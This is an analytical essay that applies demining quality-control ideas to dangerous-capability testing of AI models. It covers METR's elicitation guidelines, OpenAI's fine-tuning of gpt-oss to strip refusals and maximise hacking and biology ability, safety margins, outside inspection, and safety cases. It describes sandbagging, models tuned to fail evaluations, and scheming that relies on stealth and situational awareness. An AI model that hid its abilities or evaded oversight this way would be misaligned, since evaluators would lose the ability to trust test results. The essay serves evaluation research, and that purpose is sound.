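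The developer next prepares proxy tasks, which might be 60 practice break-ins that would take a skilled person anywhere from 15 minutes to 80 hours. METR advises splitting the tasks into two sets. Testers use one set to improve the model's tools and training and keep the other for the final measurement, so that they don't mistake a setup tuned to particular tasks for a general one. The easy tasks are partly a check on the testers' work, because if a model fails tasks well within its ability, something is probably wrong with the setup.

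The developer then sets the score at which it would withdraw the claim, before seeing any results, because almost any score can be described afterwards as comfortably low. If experts judge that the real attack would take a skilled person about 40 hours, the developer might set the threshold at completing 40-hour tasks half the time. A stricter developer would set it at one time in ten, because an attacker can try again.

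METR's minimum for tools is a command line, room for the model to reason step by step, and some way to handle tasks too long for its context window. If the developer has several versions of the model or its supporting software, the highest-scoring one counts.

The attacker's budget determines the number of attempts. With $10,000, an attacker can afford 500 attempts at $20 each. Testers may run fewer and extrapolate, but they have to account for similarity between attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 27 independent attempts give about a 75% chance of at least one success. If the attempts are so similar that n of them are equivalent to only √n independent ones, reaching the same 75% takes about 730 attempts.

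Further training matters even if ordinary users can't train the model. METR gives three reasons to measure more than the model's current performance. Someone might steal or download the weights and train them. Users may find prompts and tools that the testers didn't think of. And a developer could have adjusted the model to fail the tests while leaving most of the underlying ability intact.

After the runs, testers read the transcripts. METR asks for a written explanation of every failure, and sorts failures into three groups:

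| Failure | Example | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix and unrelated to real ability | The software cuts off half the instructions, or the model refuses | Fixes it and runs the task again, or counts the run as a success |
| Trade-off: easy to fix for one task, but the fix may harm others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of its allowance | Fixes it on the practice set, or treats it as spurious |
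| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Tries to fix it on the practice set, then lets remaining failures stand |

Transcripts also show near misses. A model that completed four steps of a break-in and then mistyped a file name has failed, but it is much closer to success than one that never found the network. The tester can correct the file name and let the run continue. METR lets such judgements raise the total score but not lower it.

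Under METR's guidelines, testers continue until they have dealt with every spurious failure, and have either dealt with all other major types of failure or fixed the five most important causes and found new ones emerging. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. METR suggests checking this declaration later by asking another team to try to get better performance from the model, or by comparing its projected performance with what it eventually achieved.

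This procedure follows the principle of all reasonable effort. METR said it was trying to balance safety against cost, and hoped that a small, experienced team could finish within a month. Like the authority that reduced its digging depth, METR wanted to avoid being overly conservative. But fixing five causes of failure shows only that testers did a certain amount of work. If a sixth cause hides the dangerous ability, the model will still look harmless.

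### What current requirements have in common

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets a more demanding standard. Its signatories must use state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced method conclusively rules out the risk. When eliciting capabilities, they must minimise the chance that testers draw out too little of the model's ability or that the model deceives them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the effort must also match the abilities of likely attackers and the way people will use the model. Suggested measures include more computing power per answer, better tools and prompts, and further training.

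The requirement to match the attacker resembles the deminers' rule that the depth of a search must suit how the land will be used. "State of the art" is a weaker test than it sounds, because it compares a developer only with the rest of the field. If everyone elicits badly, the best available method may still miss much of what a model can do. METR's guidelines give testers a definite point at which to stop, but don't tie that point to what a particular attacker could do.

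The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* starts from the need to test models at the upper limit of their abilities and to find the full range of what people can use them to achieve. An experiment can show how much an elicitation method improves a model's performance, which a list of the methods tried does not.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had reported about elicitation for their leading models:

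| Company | Reported elicitation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Flexible computing limits, tools, prompts revised after failures, five attempts on some virology questions, and versions trained not to refuse in tests on weapons of mass destruction |
| OpenAI | Twelve attempts on hacking exercises, tools, and versions trained not to refuse, without saying which tests used them |
| Google DeepMind | 10 to 50 attempts on hacking tests, tools, supporting software and varied prompts |
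| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | None mentioned |

The last five companies may have done more than they reported, but a reader who doesn't know how hard a company searched can't tell what its low scores mean. Even the better reports rarely compare the testers' effort with what an attacker could do. Twelve test attempts may be plenty if the attacker targets a company that locks out intruders after three, but far too few if the attacker is searching public software for flaws at home.

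If a company publishes all its tests, a model trained on them may learn the answers. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that companies instead share their tests privately with other laboratories, governments and outside evaluators, and perhaps publish a small, partly random sample with transcripts.

### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

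In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone could download. Developers of such models had usually reported how often they refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates provide little reassurance, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible before the release.

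The team imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, and rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero without harming the model's general abilities. They then trained one version to do well at biology with a web browser, and another to solve capture-the-flag hacking exercises.

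For hacking, they trained on 264 exercises, used a separate public set to decide when to stop training, and saved the professional-level exercises for the final test. They also used five simulated networks in which an attacker must link several steps. Their main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both hacking and biology. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

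| Test | Specially trained gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one, worse on three | Generally the most capable, sometimes within the margin of error |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional hacking exercises | Worse | Not compared |
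| Simulated networks, no hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either subject, even after this training. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the version OpenAI planned to release.

This search was much better than counting refusals. The team specified an attacker, gave that attacker a large budget and used the company's own best training methods. The comparison with other open-weight models was also cautious, because the team gave the special training only to gpt-oss. Its lead would probably have been smaller if the other models had received that training too.

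The biology result leaves less room for error than the hacking result. The trained model matched o3 on the outside biology tests, so its margin of safety was roughly the gap between o3 and the threshold. That gap may have been small, since OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution. Wallace and colleagues also warn that comparisons with existing models can miss small increases that add up over several releases.

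The hacking transcripts give a different reason for doubt. Training barely improved the scores, and most failures had little to do with computer security. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, abandoned promising approaches and guessed the answer instead of continuing. Wallace and colleagues attributed these failures to limits in its general ability to carry out long tasks, for which it had already been trained extensively. METR's guidelines would classify several of them as spurious failures or trade-offs, and would have testers fix them and run the tasks again. The model also scored zero on the simulated networks, four of which the team rated as easy, and METR treats that kind of result as a possible sign of poor elicitation. However, o3 also scored zero, and none of the team's additional methods gained more than four points.

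Repeated attempts were the most promising way to raise the hacking score. The team fitted a curve of the form 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α), where p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α is lower when the attempts resemble each other. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought needing that many attempts might deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but that a well-resourced attacker could make them when searching public code for flaws. The same score can therefore support an absence claim about one kind of attack but not another.

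The study also tested whether limiting a model's training data is indirect evidence that it lacks a capability. OpenAI had removed some hazardous biological material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. O'Brien and colleagues got much stronger results from filtering, but they removed far more of the relevant material.

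Wallace and colleagues list several ways a real attacker might do better. Their training data was fairly small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, with no system for dividing work among several copies of the model. They did not put the removed biology documents back. Any of these improvements could become easier after release, and people who had downloaded gpt-oss could then make them.

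### Stopping rules for an AI search

A developer could adapt the deminers' criteria to decide when to stop searching for a capability. The figures in the right-hand column are invented, and a developer would have to justify its own.

| Criterion | In demining | In an AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A set share of the area, or a dog over all of it | At least 20 test tasks for each threat model in the claim |
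| Depth | Where earlier mines lay, and how people will use the land | At least the attacker's full budget on each task |
| Working equipment | Daily detector tests | The same setup recovers planted abilities and gets the expected score from a known model |
| Beyond the last find | A full fade-out strip with no mines | Complete failure on all tasks from two to four times as long as the longest success |
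| Diminishing returns | More work would be unreasonable for the results expected | Two different kinds of improvement in a row each add less than 5% |
| Upper limit | Unacceptable risk, whatever the effort | No claim if the result falls within the safety margin |
| Later finds | A lasting response capacity | A team that investigates reports and can withdraw the model |
| Review | New mines or a change in land use | A fixed expiry date, or sooner if tools or training change |

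All eight have to hold, so a developer can't make up for a result inside the safety margin with a longer list of methods.

The rule on diminishing returns is the easiest to misuse. Suppose the model in the electricity example can at first complete tasks that take a person two hours. Better tools raise this to 3.6 hours, and training on hacking exercises raises it to 4.5. A second set of tools raises it to 4.7, and training on different data raises it to 4.8. The last two improvements added about 4% and 2%, so under the rule the search can end.

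The scores may have levelled off because the model is near its limit or because the testers have run out of ideas. Similar methods can share a blind spot, so at least one of the last two attempted improvements should be of a different kind from the earlier ones and come from people who haven't seen the earlier work.

### Safety margins and expiry dates

The developer now has a result of 4.8 hours and a pass mark of 40. Whether that gap is wide enough depends on how accurate the measurement is and how long the claim has to hold.

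A claim limited to version 2.1 needs enough margin to cover improvements in prompts and tools until it expires. If the developer wants the claim to cover successor models as well, the margin has to be much larger. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that METR's "time horizon" doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months, or about 3.2 over six months. So if the danger threshold is a 40-hour horizon, a claim that covers successors for six months requires today's model to have a horizon below about 12.6 hours.

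That calculation treats today's horizon as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Allowing for both growth and an error of that size means dividing 40 hours by about 7.3, which gives a limit of 5.5 hours. The developer's result of 4.8 hours is just below that limit.

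Estimates of the growth rate can change. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. At 89 days, capabilities grow by a factor of about 4.1 in six months, the limit falls to 4.2 hours, and the developer's claim fails.

The developer can use the same calculation to choose an expiry date. If the true horizon is 2.3 times the measured 4.8 hours, it is about 11 hours, which is 1.86 doublings below 40 hours. That leaves 6.7 months at the slower rate and 5.4 months at the faster one. A cautious developer would let the claim expire after five months and test again before then.

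Even five months depends on the trend applying to the danger in question. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and hacking ability could grow faster or slower. A single new model can also jump ahead of the trend. The claim should therefore lapse no later than its expiry date, and the developer should test again sooner whenever it trains a substantially stronger model.

Some developers set a warning threshold below the level they consider dangerous, which gives them time to act, but it is hard to tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic has such a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and in August 2026 it published a report on the risks from its models. METR examined the report with access to private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considers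 it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A developer could avoid that uncertainty by treating the threshold as crossed once it can no longer show that it hasn't been, just as deminers treat suspect land as mined until they can show it is clear.

Nobody can withdraw a downloadable model such as gpt-oss, so the margin at release has to cover improvements in tools and training for as long as people are likely to keep using the model, and five months would be far too short.

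## Independent inspection after the search

When a mine clearance team reports that it has finished, the national authority can send someone else to search part of the land again. Deminers call this post-clearance inspection, or external quality control. The inspectors check the land itself, whereas in quality assurance, monitors watch how the team works.

*A Review of External Post-Clearance Inspection in Mine Action* (GICHD, 2012) reports that about 14 of the world's roughly 50 mine action programmes inspected cleared land this way. It concludes that these inspections are expensive and add very little confidence. An outside organisation that tests an AI model before release does a similar job, so it matters how far that conclusion applies to AI models.

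### A sampling rule from the factory

The international standard for these inspections, IMAS 09.20, grew out of work that began in late 1999. It adapts ISO 2859, a standard for checking batches of manufactured goods such as car parts. A factory inspector takes a random sample from a batch, or "lot", and rejects the whole lot if the sample contains too many defects. In demining, the lot is a piece of cleared land, and a defect is a square metre that still has an explosive in it.

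The sample size depends on the lot size, the planned use of the land and the operator's record. For 8,000 square metres of grazing land cleared by an operator with a good record, inspectors search 444 square metres. If the land is for a school and the operator has just started work, they search 1,173 square metres.

The standard also limited defects to 0.35% of square metres, or 35 in every 10,000. It compares this to a surgeon's risk of catching HIV when a glove breaks during an operation on an infected patient, but that risk has no bearing on how many mines are tolerable on a farmer's land. The figure was meant to be reviewed later, but nobody had done so by 2012.

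The standard's sample sizes suggest that finding a single mine is enough to reject a lot, even though GICHD describes 0.35% as the threshold for rejection. In a lot of 8,000 square metres, 0.35% is 28 square metres, or 28 mines at one per square metre. For an operator with a good record, the standard sets samples of 636, 444 or 334 square metres, depending on land use. These would include at least one of the 28 mines about 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Such round percentages would be expected if one find is enough for rejection. If inspectors allowed one find, the 444-square-metre sample would lead them to reject the lot only 47% of the time. GICHD's guide to clearing improvised devices is explicit that one device within the specified limits means failure.

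The 0.35% is therefore the level of contamination that the sample is designed to detect, but the operator still has to remove every mine. Plant-health inspectors use the same logic when they check imported goods for pests. They reject a consignment if the sample contains even one forbidden pest, but if it contains none, they can conclude only that infestation is probably below a certain level.

### What a sample can find

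In an example from the review, inspectors search 339 square metres of a 1,350-square-metre lot, about a quarter of it. If the operator missed one mine, the inspectors have a 25% chance of finding it, assuming they detect every mine in the area they search. The review's table also gives the chance if they detect only 90% or 50% of the mines there.

| Mines missed in the lot | Chance of finding at least one, if inspectors find every mine in the sample | If they find 90% | If they find 50% |
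|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 23% | 13% |
| 3 | 58% | 54% | 33% |
| 5 | 77% | 72% | 49% |
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 74% |

The inspection is reasonably good at catching an operator who left ten mines behind but poor at catching one who left a single mine. It also adds little confidence if the operator was probably reliable to begin with. If there was a 1% chance that the lot still held one mine, a perfect search of the sample that finds nothing lowers that chance only to 0.75%.

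The last column assumes that misses are independent, which is optimistic. Inspectors often use the same method as the team they are checking, and *Quality Standards for Demining* (Trevelyan, 2000) warns that this can lead both to miss the same mine.

Larger lots make the inspection weaker still. Six lots of 1,350 square metres would require about 2,030 square metres of inspection in total. A single lot of 8,000 square metres, with the same land use and operator, requires only 444, and the chance of finding one missed mine falls from 25% to 5.6%. This happens because the rule sets the sample size to detect a percentage. In the large lot, 0.35% means 28 mines, so even a small sample is likely to include at least one. The standard nevertheless recommends larger lots as work progresses satisfactorily, because they are more efficient to inspect.

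The tolerance looks even stranger when compared with a real minefield. An uncleared hectare with 20 mines has mines in only 0.2% of its 10,000 square metres, which is already below the limit. At the same density, a lot of 8,000 square metres would hold 16 mines. A sample of 444 square metres would miss all 16 about 40% of the time, so an operator who did no work would have a fair chance of passing. With the strictest sample, 1,173 square metres, the chance would still be about 8%.

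Trevelyan made this objection while the standard was still a draft and the proposed limit was 0.3%. He found that most minefields in Afghanistan had held fewer devices than that before clearance began. He estimated that an acceptable level there would be between one device per hectare and one per ten hectares. Inspectors cannot confirm such a level in a single field without searching almost all of it. If a hectare contains one mine, they have to search 95% of the hectare to have a 95% chance of finding it.

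Inspection can provide stronger evidence about an operator, or a whole programme, than about any one field. One of the countries in the review inspected 3.26 million square metres in 2010 and found nothing. By the 3/n rule, that puts the density of missed mines below about one per 109 hectares, far better than Trevelyan asked for. This assumes that the sample was random and the inspectors missed nothing. If they would have found only half of the mines, the bound is one per 54 hectares, which is still good. But the bound is an average, so the particular field a family is about to plough might still have been cleared badly.

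### Six countries and about four mines

GICHD visited Afghanistan, Azerbaijan, Bosnia, Colombia, Croatia and Jordan for its review, and replaced their names with letters in the results. None of the six followed IMAS 09.20 exactly. In Country B, the national version was so complicated that inspectors routinely ignored it.

| Country | Share of land inspected | Square metres inspected in 2010 | What inspectors found |
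|---|---|---|---|
| A | At most 5% | 635,000 | 8 mines since 2004 |
| B | 1% | 500,000 | 5 serious failures in 2009 and 2 in 2010, possibly not all mines |
| C | 10% to 30% | 2.64 million | No mines since 2003, but other explosives about 14 times in ten years |
| D | 10%, only where monitors had seen problems | No figure | 2 serious failures in 2010, neither of them a mine |
| E | 23% | 3.26 million | Nothing since 2006 |
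| F | Part of every area, mostly where mines had been | 14,000 | 3 mines since 2006 |

The review leaves out Country D, which had no figure for 2010, and puts the total area at 7.1 million square metres, the cost at $5.9 million and the number of mines found at close to six. These are the figures people usually take from the review, but the cost and the number of mines need correcting.

The review's count of 5.7 mines is too high because it includes two finds from Country D, which were not mines and came from land that the total area leaves out. Without them, the count is 3.7. The counts are fractional because the review used a yearly average for Countries A and F. The cost is probably too low. GICHD assumed a price of $0.82 per square metre, while the three countries with their own estimates paid between about $1.70 and $4.10. Even at the low price, inspectors spent about $1.6 million for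 each mine they found.

They also took time. Inspection often added five to ten days to a task, and sometimes more, during which nobody could use the land.

### Checking the work instead of the land

GICHD concludes that most programmes would get better value from watching how operators work. It believes stricter quality assurance could have prevented teams from missing most of the mines that inspectors found, especially where a team had not cleared to the required depth. A monitor who watches a deminer check the depth of a hole can correct a mistake that day, before the team repeats it across a whole field.

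Preference Consulting, a Swedish company that did the mathematics for the review, found that clearance in Bosnia was already far better than the standard required. It calculated that, under the standard's rules for rejecting land, the best sampling plan was not to sample. Ekenberg, Fasth and Larsson (2018) also conclude in *Hazards and quality control in humanitarian demining* that sampling adds little confidence, and argue that programmes should take into account the uncleared land they could be working on instead. The review priced inspection at the cost of clearance, so deminers could have cleared another seven square kilometres for the same $5.9 million.

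The review would keep inspection as an option for new operators, teams with a poor record and places where mines are easy to miss. Operators with a good record would face little or no inspection. IMAS 09.20 already allowed inspectors to reduce or skip inspections for such operators, but the national rules rarely did.

IMAS 09.20 required random samples because only those can support an estimate for the whole lot. An inspector who goes straight to the places most likely to hold missed mines has a better chance of finding one, but can't estimate how common they are elsewhere. Targeting is usually worth this limitation if the aim is to decide whether this land is safe to hand over.

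Checking the process can also miss problems, because a team can follow an inadequate procedure perfectly. In the UNMAS case of the Type 72 mine, the teams followed their procedure, but their detectors could not reliably detect the mine. A monitor would have approved their work, and so would an inspector with the same detector. An inspector with a newer detector might have found the mine.

Trevelyan proposed a way to measure the demining process while it is under way. Supervisors would throw small, individually numbered metal targets from a safe lane into ground that deminers were about to clear. The deminers would know that targets were there but not how many or where. Recovering all of 200 random targets would show, with roughly 87% confidence (Trevelyan rounds this up to 90%), that the deminers had covered at least 99% of the area. A set of 40 to 50 buried targets would measure how deep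 the detectors reached in that soil.

This method avoids Gaal's main objection to secret tests, which was that deminers who learned of one might stop believing that a minefield was real. Here the minefield is real and everybody knows about the targets. Supervisors can also collect plenty of data by adding as many targets as they like, whereas inspectors have to wait for a missed mine. The method's weakness is that a stamped piece of metal may be easier to detect than a mine with almost no metal in it. In 2000 the method still needed field trials.

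### What a low count can hide

All six countries wanted to keep inspecting, mostly because an operator that expects an inspection has a reason to do the work properly. An operator that fails has to clear the land again and may lose its reputation. Some authorities thought this mattered most for commercial companies competing for contracts on price.

If inspection works this way, finding few mines could be a sign of success, and the cost per mine found is a poor measure of inspection's value. But nobody has measured the effect. GICHD responds that most programmes do without inspection and that people in the field don't think their land is any worse. This view of the land is also only an impression, since the review acknowledges that there are very few statistics on accidents on cleared land.

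A low count can also mean that the inspection was weak. In Country B, according to unofficial reports, 83 missed mines and other explosives turned up in 2010 on land already handed over. Inspectors recorded only two serious failures that year, but they had checked just 1% of the land. If both failures were mines and the sample was random, that would suggest about 200 mines in the whole area. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on two finds, and inspectors partly chose places where mines were more likely, which would make it too high. Even so, two failures in such a small sample were less reassuring than the count alone suggests.

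Both sides can be right about Country B. Two hundred mines in 50 square kilometres can be a concern even though the density, one per 25 hectares, is better than the level Trevelyan considered acceptable.

The independence of the inspectors also varied. In Country A, the authority's monitors planned each inspection, but the organisation that had cleared the land carried it out. Country A did have the useful practice of recording a serious failure whenever deminers had left a large piece of metal uninvestigated. Scrap metal is much more common than mines, so inspectors can use it to judge how carefully a team searched without waiting for a missed mine. Country A's inspectors found about one mine a year, but serious failures led to the re-clearance of 55,182 square metres in 2010.

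In 2012 GICHD called for a complete revision of IMAS 09.20, and newer guidance on inspection appears in IMAS 07.40. According to GICHD's guide to improvised devices, an annex to IMAS 07.40 requires that any inspection method be able to indicate any potential target, so inspectors may consider methods that the clearance team did not use. This directly addresses Trevelyan's worry about missing the same mine twice. Inspection remains part of the process in Lebanon, where LMAC's *NMAS 07.40 Monitoring Mine Action Organizations and Operations* (2023) has finished land inspected before handover, after a first stage of quality assurance.

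### Outside tests of AI models

An outside test of a model can serve the same purpose as an inspection if it could overturn the developer's result. In a modest example from the work on gpt-oss, biology tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio made the specially trained model look somewhat stronger than the company's own tests had, but OpenAI's conclusion stayed the same.

How much an outside tester can find depends on time and access. In the auditing game, the blue team had an average of 48 person-hours per model and still missed Cedar until it could train that model. If a tester who can only send prompts for a few days finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

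An inspection report on a model should state at least how many hours the testers had, whether they could train the model, whether they had a version that did not refuse requests, and what computing budget they used.

### Sampling without a map

The arithmetic of IMAS 09.20 requires a known area, and no one has a map of everything an attacker might ask a model to do. But an outside tester can still sample the developer's own work, which is finite. Suppose a developer reports 12,000 failed attempts at practice break-ins, and a tester reads 300 randomly chosen transcripts and finds that every failure was real. By the 3/n rule, at most about 1% of the 12,000 failures were spurious, caused for instance by software that cut the model off. This is a useful check on the developer's honesty and care, but it still allows for up to about 120 spurious failures, and any of those attempts might have succeeded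 with the fault repaired.

Reading the developer's transcripts can't reveal an ability that the developer's tests didn't bring out, and repeating those tests adds little. A tester with limited time should therefore check a small random sample of the developer's results and spend most of that time on methods the developer didn't try.

That effort should be targeted, because choosing tasks at random loses most of its advantage when there is no known population to sample. The obvious places to start are the tasks where the model came closest to succeeding, the risk models that the developer left out because they seemed too hard, and any new tool that appeared after the developer finished testing. If a targeted test finds something, it casts doubt on the claim, but if it finds nothing, the tester can't turn that result into a rate for all the things users might try. Targeted checks of a minefield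 have the same limitation.

Outside testers need testing too. If they find no more than the developer did, either the developer was thorough or the testers were weak. Giving the testers a second model with a hidden hacking ability, without telling them which model has it, would help show which explanation is right. If they miss that ability, their failure to find one in the real model is weak evidence that it has none.

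### Why process checks are not yet enough for AI

GICHD's main conclusion rests on inspections that re-searched millions of square metres and found very few mines, which is good evidence that standard clearance methods work when teams follow them. AI has no comparable record showing that a model is safe when a developer follows METR's guidelines or anyone else's, so an auditor cannot assume that it is enough to check a company's testing procedure without also testing the model.

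The prior probability also differs. Searching a field again adds little when there is only a 1% chance that it still holds a mine. A model close to the danger threshold may be much more likely to have the capability, which makes a good second search far more useful. If the chance is 20%, a search that finds the capability half the time when it is present has a 10% chance of finding it, and finding nothing lowers the chance that the model has it to about 11%.

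Cost per find is also a poor guide for models, because a missed capability is present in every copy of the model, while a missed mine threatens the people who use one field. Although a million dollars spent on finding one mine might have saved more lives elsewhere, the same amount spent on finding one dangerous capability could prevent a release to millions of users.

Expecting an independent inspection should make AI developers search more carefully, as it does deminers, but only if failing the inspection has consequences. A demining authority can refuse to accept the land. If an AI tester works at the developer's invitation and can't delay the release or publish the results, the developer has much less reason to search properly beforehand.

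The response should also go beyond fixing the specific failure that the tester found. When inspectors in Country A find a serious failure, the operator has to clear the whole lot again, because whatever caused one miss may have caused others. If outside testers get a model to complete a break-in, just training it to refuse that prompt would be like removing the one mine and handing over the field. The developer should instead find out why its own tests missed the ability, correct the cause, and run all the tests again.

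## Written safety cases that argue from inability

An outside tester can overturn a developer's conclusion only if the developer has explained how the conclusion follows from the tests. A written safety case sets out this reasoning step by step, so that critics can challenge each step separately. Two examples that argue from inability are a 2024 template for safety cases about hacking and Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which outside reviewers examined in 2026.

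### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the safety arguments a developer could make into four kinds. In an inability argument, the developer claims that its AI systems could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. In a control argument, it claims only that they could not do so given measures such as monitoring. In a trustworthiness argument, it claims that the systems could cause a catastrophe but reliably behave as intended. In a deference argument, it relies on credible AI advisers' judgment that the systems are safe. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four in this order as models improve.

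The difference between inability and control matters when a model runs without its original controls, for example because someone copied the weights or a customer installed it in a factory. A control argument no longer applies in these cases, but an inability argument does because the model still lacks the ability.

In a standard inability argument, a red team lists strategies that users or the model might follow to cause a catastrophe, then designs proxy tasks that the model would have to be able to do for those strategies to work. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after training on them. The developer must also show that this training reliably brings out the ability if the model has it, that the model will stay incapable while it is in use, and that the red team is about as good as users at finding strategies. Clymer and colleagues consider this last claim hard to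 justify, since users will write supporting software that no red team thought of. A developer might answer that such software will add little, or that the developer can watch for improvements and reassess the model.

### The cyber template, claim by claim

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out in full the AI Security Institute's template for applying this form of argument to hacking. Its notation separates claims, the evidence for them, and the arguments that connect the two. Most of the arguments are of two types. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, and needs a further claim that the parts cover everything. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, such as practice exercises in place of real break-ins, and needs a further claim that the two are similar enough. The template also records "defeaters",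 which are reasons for doubt that would undermine a step if true.

The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues chose not to put a number on "unacceptable" because nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical risk. Buhl and colleagues used one in ten million per year in their sketch, but only as an illustration, and they did not claim that a safety case built that way would be sound.

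The template then divides all attacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks the developer promises to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case if something new appears, and take the model offline quickly if necessary. This half of the case does not argue from inability, and the promise offers little protection once the weights are public. Goemans and colleagues add that harm could occur before the developer responds, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

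For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models. In the worked example, the claim is that the model cannot "uplift" a technical non-expert who wants to find or exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Uplift occurs only if the non-expert, with the model's help, performs as well as someone in the next tier of attackers, a "cybersecurity apprentice". This excludes a non-expert who gets most of the way there, and one who carries out ten times as many attacks at the same level of skill. Goemans and colleagues list the second exclusion as a matter for further research. The developer's list of risk models may also be incomplete, because governments keep some methods of attack secret.

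The next claim concerns proxy tasks, which in the template are two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Each set has a score that the model must stay below. To set that score, the developer has to know how well each tier of attacker does without the model. Suppose non-experts with only a search engine solve 10% of the exercises and apprentices solve 40%. The claim would still hold if a non-expert solved 35% with the model's help, even though the model had more than tripled that person's score. The baselines are also uncertain, because volunteers may not try as hard as criminals would. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose exercises that the model does badly on. Testing the two skills separately also may not show what someone could achieve by combining them.

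The developer also has to choose evaluation settings. In one, people work on the exercises with the model's help, which shows what a beginner could do with a chatbot. In another, the model works alone or with occasional hints. This setting matters because someone with technical skill could get better results by building an agent from the model than by chatting with it. Testing in only one setting provides little evidence about the other kind of attacker.

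The lowest-level claim in the template is narrow enough to check, for instance that the model scored below the apprentice baseline on one set of exercises in one setting. The developer must then show that the testers made no material errors, tried hard enough to elicit the ability, and were not misled by sandbagging. Some attackers will have advantages testers lack, such as a state's private database of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues would allow for this by lowering the danger threshold. In 2024 they thought that existing models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, and that training on correct examples would expose it in most cases. The later auditing game supported the claim about training when the examples came from the test in question, but less so when they came from a different test.

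Goemans and colleagues claim that they have considered every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks, and that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score, but they give no evidence for either claim. They acknowledge this, and say that uncertainty about completeness is perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

They also treat every claim as simply true or false, and suggest that later versions could use probabilities, which could make a large difference. Suppose a case has eight links, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the links are independent, the chance that all eight hold is 66%. Without that assumption, it could be as low as 60%. To guarantee 99% overall, the assessor would need to be about 99.9% confident in every link. If a link fails, the model may still be safe, but the case no longer shows that it is, and the assessor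 is left with whatever they believed before reading it.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In their 2025 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a safety case about scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming even if its aims were bad.

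*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) summarises DeepMind's argument as two premises. The first is that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness means the model knows relevant facts about itself and how people use and oversee it, can apply those facts to its aims, and looks for more. The second premise is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

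DeepMind supported the first premise by comparing the model with human employees. Oversight has generally stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For situational awareness, DeepMind cited a consensus among experts.

For the second premise, the researchers ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the March version solved two of the five stealth challenges and two of the eleven awareness challenges, and concludes that it had not reached the level of concern. These scores are low but not zero, so the conclusion depends on how many successes count as having the ability. The researchers described their thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary".

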